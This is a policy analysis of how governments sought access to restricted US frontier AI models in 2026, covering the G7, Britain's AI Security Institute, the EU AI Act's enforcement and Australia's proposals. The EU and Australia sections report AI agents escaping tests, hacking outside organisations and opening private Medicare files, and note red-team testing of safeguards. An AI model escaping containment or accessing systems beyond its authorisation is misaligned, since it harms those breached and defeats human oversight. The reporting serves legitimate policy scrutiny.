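### The G7's trusted-partners proposal

Delegates from several countries raised the idea of a "trusted partners" exemption with Lutnick at the summit's opening dinner on Monday 15 June. Selected partners would get access to advanced American models despite the ban on foreign nationals, three diplomats told Reuters, as ThePrint reported. Supporters said this would strengthen cyber defences against rivals such as China. Macron led the talks with other leaders and company heads, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

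The diplomats had not settled who would qualify. One said the partners could be countries or companies, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). If India qualified as a country, its government could presumably decide which banks and power companies used the models, but if American officials approved companies one by one, the Indian government could only lobby for them.

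No country appears to have won its own exemption. The order made this difficult because Lutnick had required Anthropic to apply for the licences. A foreign government could ask Anthropic to apply or ask Lutnick to approve, and the Europeans spoke to both. The White House answered only that it had "an open line of communication" with allies and would deal with the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

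The leaders did not agree on the proposal at Evian, and one of the diplomats had said beforehand that no statement on it would follow. They did agree on several less contentious matters:

- They supported the sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards in methods for assessing AI models, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*.
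- They asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information and identify best practices, where appropriate.
- They gave finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts the task of assessing what frontier models could do to financial stability, productivity and jobs.

None of this gave a foreign bank or testing institute a right to use a model. Common assessment methods could still help in the long run, because a government that accepts another's test results has less need to run its own tests. Macron left the summit hoping for progress on access in the coming weeks, but nothing in writing obliged the United States to make any.

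On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. The G7 proposal had used the same phrase, but Lutnick meant a list of American companies and agencies. According to Hiru News, approved companies no longer needed a licence for employees who were not American citizens. An Indian engineer at an approved company in Seattle could therefore use Mythos 5, but an Indian bank could not. American critics also objected to the list, including John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, who complained that no one knew how the government picked the companies or why it excluded everyone else.

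Four days later, the department lifted the ban, so the exemptions in the G7 proposal were no longer needed. Foreign access to the most restricted models remained a separate problem. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the American government before extending Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad. ENISA did not get the model until September.

By then the White House had a different arrangement from the one the diplomats had discussed. A senior official told Politico that the policy for "every new frontier model" was for the government to review it and secure American systems before companies shared it with American partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first. Enikos' Greek report *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic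 να μην διαθέσουν* says the company was again coordinating with the government on access for international partners. Foreign organisations still had to wait for a decision on each model, and there was no published list of trusted countries or criteria for joining one.

### Why access came back

Anthropic's bargaining in Washington explains the reversal better than the appeals at Evian do. Its technical staff met officials almost every day after the order arrived. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined their meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Anthropic then worked closely with the government to train a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases.

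Anthropic also had domestic support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration on 14 June to lift the restrictions. They argued that the ban made it harder for defenders to prevent attacks, Reuters reported.

Lutnick, too, gave domestic reasons. In his letter of 26 June he credited Anthropic's work with the government for "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). His department had assessed the risk of the models ending up in the wrong hands, and he had decided that the safeguards were adequate. He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He does not mention allies in the passages that news organisations have quoted.

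Lutnick chose only American organisations for the first group to regain Mythos 5, and foreign partners were still waiting when the controls ended. If pressure from allies had been decisive, he would probably have included at least some of them. Foreign users regained Fable 5 on the same day as Americans, but the new filter explains that just as well as diplomacy does.

Allied pressure may still have helped a little. Lutnick heard the complaints in person, and Macron gave him a commercial reason to limit the damage. Fear of losing foreign customers probably influenced Anthropic too. The company, last valued at more than $900 billion, had filed confidentially to go public, and investors would not welcome a product that a cabinet secretary could switch off abroad. This gave Anthropic a reason to settle quickly, but it did not give the government a reason to back down.

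Leicht goes further and calls the allies collateral damage. He thinks the administration did not seriously consider how the order would affect them, and that some foreign protests were based on the mistaken belief that a measure so harmful to allies must have been about them. He has no direct evidence of what officials considered, and Lutnick's letter was explicitly about foreign users. But the dispute ended with concessions from Anthropic, and the terms included none of the allies' requests.

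Anthropic promised to give designated American agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to have its staff help the agencies test them. It also promised to report serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse to the American government quickly, to provide computing power for government testing and research, and to work with the government and other companies on a common voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

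Anthropic has started drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners for scoring ways around a model's safeguards. Each would be scored on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale could prevent another dispute like the one in June, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a weakness was. Anthropic has invited other developers to join and hopes the work will be the start of a template for global coordination. So far, the companies drafting the standard are American, and Anthropic's announcement gives foreign governments no role in writing it.

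The agreement between Anthropic and the American government affected foreign users immediately. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. A programmer in Nairobi now has more harmless requests blocked because of an agreement that Kenya had no part in negotiating.

The Commerce Department can restrict access again whenever it sees fit, according to Axios. Another order could be worse for foreign users because it might be easier to apply. In June American customers lost Fable 5 too, which gave Anthropic and its supporters a strong case for restoring it. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider controls that establish the nationality of their AI users. If Anthropic can establish its users' nationality, it will be able to obey a similar order without cutting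 off American citizens, and foreign users will have fewer allies in Washington.

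## Britain's access to unreleased American models

Britain has no frontier AI developer, and before Mythos it had already prepared to depend on other countries' models by working to become unusually good at testing them. If companies and governments came to rely on British tests, Britain could influence the standards for frontier AI without building the models itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos in April 2026, is central to that strategy. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them.

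### What AISI's access consisted of

AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at a Bletchley Park summit.

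The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it wants "to affect how AI is developed" and to shape policy worldwide. AI minister Kanishka Narayan says in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI tests leading systems with their developers and finds weaknesses that can be fixed before the systems are widely used. The government hopes this will "raise standards across the sector".

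Developers voluntarily agree to give AISI models before deployment, and AISI measures what the models can do and tries to get around their safeguards. Some tests need versions that ordinary customers never see. In its hardest cyberattack test, AISI ran OpenAI's models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping attackers, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

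AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The public also cannot check how complete AISI's access is. In January 2026, Narayan was asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. He replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

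This secrecy makes AISI's failures hard to judge. In a Commons debate in May, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's model Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. AISI may have missed the problem, xAI may have ignored a warning, or AISI may never have had access to the model.

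The arrangement with Anthropic, at least, worked well in the spring. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been among the few bodies to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* describes how ministers cited that finding in a letter telling business leaders to strengthen their defences. Britain could warn its companies based on its own tests, while most governments had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the model could do.

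### The American review system

The American system is officially based on President Trump's executive order of 2 June on voluntary reviews. Most of what is known about the rest of it comes from unnamed sources.

Officials discussed the framework for these reviews with companies at a closed White House meeting on 4 August, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The White House had not published the framework and might keep it private. People familiar with the meeting said that the government would not test open-weight models, including those of Chinese companies. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that the framework needed to be flexible and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

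The exemption leaves a large gap, because Chinese developers now publish open-weight models that rival the leading American ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory reviews for both open-weight and closed models. But a government can delay an open-weight model only before its developer publishes it, and a voluntary American programme gives Chinese companies little reason to wait.

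The AI Security Institute (AISI) can download and test open-weight models without asking anyone's permission. It found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. To test more advanced abilities, AISI needs a developer's cooperation.

The administration may also have taken control of who gets restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to two people who spoke to CNBC, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their partner lists, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said that participation was voluntary. Companies may still have felt that they had little choice, especially as the June order had forced Anthropic to switch off its best models a few weeks earlier.

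The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that by September American companies were eager to join the White House's "trusted partner" programme but had trouble finding out how it worked. The programme gives members the most advanced models before their public release. The G7's trusted-partners proposal in June was meant to restore access for allies, but under the White House programme the American government chooses the partners. A foreign bank that satisfies Anthropic may now also have to satisfy officials in Washington without knowing their criteria.

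### The dispute of September and October

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on a Financial Times report, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of a model's pre-release testing. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

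Some of them suspected, without confirmation, that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the same Financial Times report. The retelling adds that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to new models.

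The Cabinet Office said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release that same week. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the same in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He also wrote that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to no organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Britain had therefore lost its privileged position, but Anthropic had not singled it out.

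De Zoete also argued that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reported. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to learn what the newest models can do, since Astra and Mythos 5.1 were both at the frontier. But safeguards differ from company to company, so AISI could not find a weakness in Anthropic's filters by testing OpenAI's.

Parliament also had trouble getting information. In a letter of 7 September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*), the chair complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting.

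Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September, during the UN General Assembly. On the trip, he proposed a leading role for AISI in AI safety and told business leaders he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The same day, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on military AI, as War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports.

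Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Its anonymous sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official, also anonymous, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with both companies and the American government.

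A senior American official said this was already the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra, unless American agencies had finished with each model first. The policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. A government could reasonably want to secure its own systems first, but that delays its partners in securing theirs.

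The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October and said that Narayan had lobbied for it. In a London speech the next day, Narayan said Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

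Narayan's official statement is narrower than the headlines. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, and by saying "retain" he avoided conceding a wider loss. The one model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI provided better evidence of access on 1 December, when it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, but its access to Anthropic's most restricted models remains in doubt.

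Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption could have been longer or shorter. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

### What testing skill could and could not buy

AISI's record probably earned Britain better treatment than other allies received. Australia, Canada and New Zealand belong to the same intelligence alliance as Britain, but their organisations reportedly had to wait until June for Mythos, which AISI had in April. AISI's three years of useful work for the companies explains that difference, since all four countries have close relationships with Washington. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, and each one gives a developer a reason to send the next model.

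The American government needs AISI less than the companies do because it has its own testers, which may be why AISI's skill counted for less in September. British ministers regained access by talking to Washington, and Narayan attributed his confidence to those conversations and to a long relationship of trust. AISI's reputation presumably helped him make the case, but no American official has publicly explained the reversal.

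In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed in writing to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's list of partnerships. That agreement might have protected Britain, but it did not stop the White House from making its request. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes a long-standing British expectation that closeness to Washington would guarantee access to frontier technology. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

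Parliament could pass a law requiring companies to share models with AISI. That would help if a company were reluctant, since Britain could penalise it or restrict its sales. It would help much less if the American government forbade the transfer, because the company would then have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

Early access matters more than it used to because AISI's tests go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network for a model to attack. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time AISI used the test. An institute that loses access to the newest models for half a year could end up preparing tests that are already too easy.

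The government has responded by promising AISI another £120 million in the October budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. More staff and computing power will improve the tests, but Britain still depends on others for the models.

### Institutes in other countries

Britain has more secure influence over how other governments test AI models. AISI publishes Inspect, a software framework for running these tests that anyone can use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use it, and they think it could become the industry's standard tool. Britain, which has no frontier developer, would then have set a de facto standard that Washington could not withdraw. A shared tool makes results easier to compare, but each developer still decides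 which result is bad enough to delay a release.

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar institutes, often with British help. In 2024 governments agreed to link them in an international network. In its first joint exercise, that November, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that each of them could run without special permission. The network compares methods and leaves each government to decide what is safe. In December 2025 its members dropped the word "safety" from its name and adopted one that better fits this role, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

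AISI's Mythos results increased other governments' interest in its methods. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, and would use the institutes' July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models. She added that this should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

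The AI Security Institute reports that an agreement made in May with Australia's institute covers best practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings. The 2024 agreement with the Americans also covered access to models. Australia and most of the network's other members have no frontier models to offer. They can share the work of testing but cannot replace the access lost if an American developer stops cooperating.

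Britain has also been cautious about joining other middle powers in public. In October, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes Britain as "noticeably absent". Ministers may have wanted to avoid irritating Washington while AISI's access was in question, though that is a guess. Chatham House thinks Britain could strengthen its position by both coordinating these countries and leading on AI security. The two roles may conflict if coordination means criticising the government that controls AISI's access.

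### The 2027 G20 presidency

Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to turn AISI's expertise into international rules. He wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four proposed guardrails:

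- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third would matter most to AISI, because outside testing would no longer depend only on a developer's goodwill. The announcement does not say who would appoint the experts or whether they could see a model before release. A compact that let developers' home governments decide both questions would give Britain no more than it has now.

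AISI is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. In a letter to Burnham, AISI wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a good argument for international work on testing, but it also means that any standards agreed in 2027 may need frequent revision.

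The larger obstacle is political, because the G20 works by consensus and the president of the United States, a member, has already rejected global regulation. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommends that Britain pursue "coalitions of the willing", including during its G20 presidency. A smaller group could adopt AISI's standards without American consent. But most frontier developers would be outside its members' jurisdiction, and would have to follow the standards only if the members made them a condition of doing business in their countries.

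## Conditions for market entry in the European Union and Australia

The European Union (EU) can set conditions for the models that companies sell to its 450 million people, though it cannot make an American company sell it a model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that break those conditions. Australia, with only about 27 million people, announced similar conditions in November after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website.

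### The Brussels effect

A company that changes a product to meet EU rules often sells the new version everywhere, because one version costs less than two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. A customer in Kenya may end up with a product built to EU rules even though no Kenyan legislator voted for them. In her book *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford names five conditions:

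- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the staff, expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are strict, so a product that meets them is usually legal elsewhere too.
- The target of the rules cannot easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can leave.
- Companies cannot cheaply divide their conduct by market.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) estimated the EU's share of the global AI market at 15 per cent or more. A company that leaves the EU gives up all its profit there, so the size of the market discourages companies from leaving. Whether a company sells its European version elsewhere depends more on the EU's share of the global market. If 85 per cent of its customers live outside the EU and would prefer fewer restrictions, keeping two versions may be more profitable. The estimate predates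 ChatGPT, so it is only a rough guide to the market for frontier models.

European users, such as hospitals, are unlikely to relocate to avoid an EU law, but developers can move their work more easily. The leading American companies already do most of their training and testing outside the EU, so the EU can influence that work only by setting conditions for selling the finished model there.

Developers can vary some of their conduct by market, but not all of it. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no company is likely to train a separate one for Europe. A test for dangerous abilities gives the same result in every country, and anyone in the world can read a published safety report. But developers can easily vary safeguards, release dates and lists of approved users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The Brussels effect should therefore work better for testing and documentation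 than for access, which is what most governments asked for in 2026.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text of the four duties that apply to the developers of all such models:

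- Keep documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to regulators on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two do not apply to a model that a developer releases under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

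A systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure, though the Commission is reviewing this threshold. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places additional duties on developers of these models, who must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

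According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the EU requires something the policy left out.

### The code of practice

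Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, at least until European technical standards are ready. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that sets out in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. Before releasing a model, it must examine at least the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explains the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. After release, it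 must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents within fixed periods, such as two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Much of what the EU asks for resembles the companies' own earlier safety frameworks, and companies still choose their own limits on acceptable risk. The main addition is a regulator that can see and challenge their reasoning. This overlap makes the Brussels effect hard to measure, because a company that publishes a safety framework worldwide may be following the EU, its own earlier policy or California's SB 53.

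The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

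A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act. It must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. Meta therefore remained free to choose its method but was less certain that the Commission would accept it.

### The powers and the maximum fine

The AI Office is the only body that can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the office could not punish them for the first year. It can now demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission still prefers to start with technical discussions and to use these powers if the discussions fail.

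The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

€20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must give a company a hearing before fining it, and must take into account any commitments the company made under the code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

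If the same developer earns 15 per cent of its turnover in the EU, or €3 billion a year, the largest possible fine equals about ten weeks of its EU sales. One such fine would be a poor reason to leave, even allowing for profits being smaller than sales. If the developer earned only 3 per cent of its turnover in the EU, the fine could equal a whole year of EU sales, and leaving would look much more attractive. A penalty based on worldwide turnover therefore puts the most pressure to leave on companies that earn the smallest share of their turnover in the EU.

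### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, and the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their additional duties.

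The AI Office put its hardest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, it asked whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

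Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions the previous Friday. She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. The companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen added that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing, which limits what reporting duties can achieve.

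Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in October, but requests for information come before a formal investigation. People familiar with the matter later told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within the month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

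In their defence, the companies could cite the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet put on the market or into service. MLex (2026) reported that tests in real-world conditions do not qualify, but that it is unclear whether the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company.

A Commission official said that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The European Commission's *General FAQ* offers some further support, because it extends developers'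 duties to certain internal uses of a model, such as those that affect the rights of people in the EU.

The official's interpretation fits the purpose of the real-world exception, since an escaped agent is no longer in a closed test. It fits less well with rules that are meant to start when a company puts a model on the market. If the companies convinced a court that the rules start only then, the EU could regulate the models its citizens buy but couldn't use these rules against an unreleased model that attacks a European server. The official's argument depends on an effect on the EU market, so Virkkunen's question about which incidents happened in Europe matters.

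### Does the AI Office have the capacity?

Of Bradford's five conditions, the EU meets regulatory capacity least securely. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in the spring that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

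A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become its lead scientific adviser. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. The whistleblower channel could be particularly useful for incidents inside a laboratory, since employees may know about an escape that their employer has not reported.

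A small staff can send questionnaires to 30 companies, but checking the answers will be harder. To challenge a company's claim that a model is safe, the AI Office would need people who could test the model themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The office has stronger legal powers than the British institute but less of a record in testing unreleased models.

### American pressure and European delays

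Bradford's conditions assume that a company weighs the cost of obeying EU rules against the value of the market, but they leave out the possibility that its home government could punish the EU for enforcing those rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July 2026. He has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension.

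A tariff would hurt European exporters who have nothing to do with AI. A €600 million fine could therefore cost the EU much more than it collects, and the Commission has to consider this even when its legal case is strong. The Commission has not publicly cited American pressure as a reason for delaying action against either company. It began sending formal requests within weeks of gaining its powers, so the tariff threat has not stopped the early stages of enforcement.

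The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The final version delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028.

The delay had reasons besides any concession to Washington. The proposal linked the new dates to the readiness of technical standards, and European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a pause in 2025. The delay left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models intact, and the Omnibus tightened one rule by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. When that ban took effect on 2 December, the Commission sent requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta under a separate law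 on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Could the EU regulate itself out of access?

Critics of the AI Act worry that developers will respond to strict conditions by withholding their best models from Europe. In 2024, Meta kept its first Llama models that could process images out of the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple delayed its AI features there. Meta was mainly worried about EU data protection law and Apple about EU competition law, but a developer that dislikes the AI Act could do the same.

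The risk could also reinforce itself. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a very costly AI Act could shrink the EU's share of the world market, giving companies less reason to follow EU rules. European businesses without the best models might grow more slowly and buy less AI, which would benefit their rivals elsewhere.

The events of 2026 give this worry less support than one might expect. Anthropic said it made European banks wait for Mythos for security reasons, and the June order applied to all foreign users. The reported list of countries with access included seven EU members, where the AI Act's duties already applied, but not Singapore, which has no comparable law. Britain had no such law either, and AISI still failed to get Mythos 5.1. ENISA received Mythos 5 a month after the Commission gained the power to fine Anthropic.

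The largest companies also seem able to bear the cost of the current rules. They do much of the required testing anyway, and most have signed the code. The objection would be stronger if the Commission made companies wait a long time for approval or demanded model changes that customers elsewhere did not want. It is also stronger for smaller developers, which have fewer sales to spread the cost over.

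Market size gives the EU little leverage over access to the most restricted models. Anthropic did not depend on European sales of Mythos, so it could leave the EU out without losing much business. The AI Office could in principle demand access to a model to check that it complies with the Act, but that access would be for the regulator's evaluations and would not let a bank in Frankfurt use the model to repair its software. A company that had not put the model on the European market could also argue that the Act did not apply. The EU can use its market to influence how developers document and test the models they sell there, but it has no similar way to make them offer a model in Europe.

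### The Medicare incident in Australia

According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an OpenAI agent collecting public data about health in Australia accessed three government websites in June 2026, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent gathered some public information but also opened private files containing general data on Medicare.

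OpenAI did not notice the breach until August and told the Australian government in September by writing to a public email inbox. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally informed the government. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach as minor.

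Australian authorities had few ways to respond. The agent had reportedly broken no existing law. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences.

A duty to report incidents quickly could have shortened the delay between August and September, but OpenAI could not have reported in June or July what it had not yet noticed. To shorten the delay before OpenAI noticed, a rule would have to make companies monitor their agents better. Virkkunen described the same difficulty in Europe.

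### Australia's proposed conditions

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and said it would legislate for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. A new regulator would enforce the rules with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties. Five have rough equivalents in the EU, and the sixth is to respond as standards and rules change.

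| Subject | EU | Australia's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the model and its infrastructure | Maintain controls at every stage of development and deployment |
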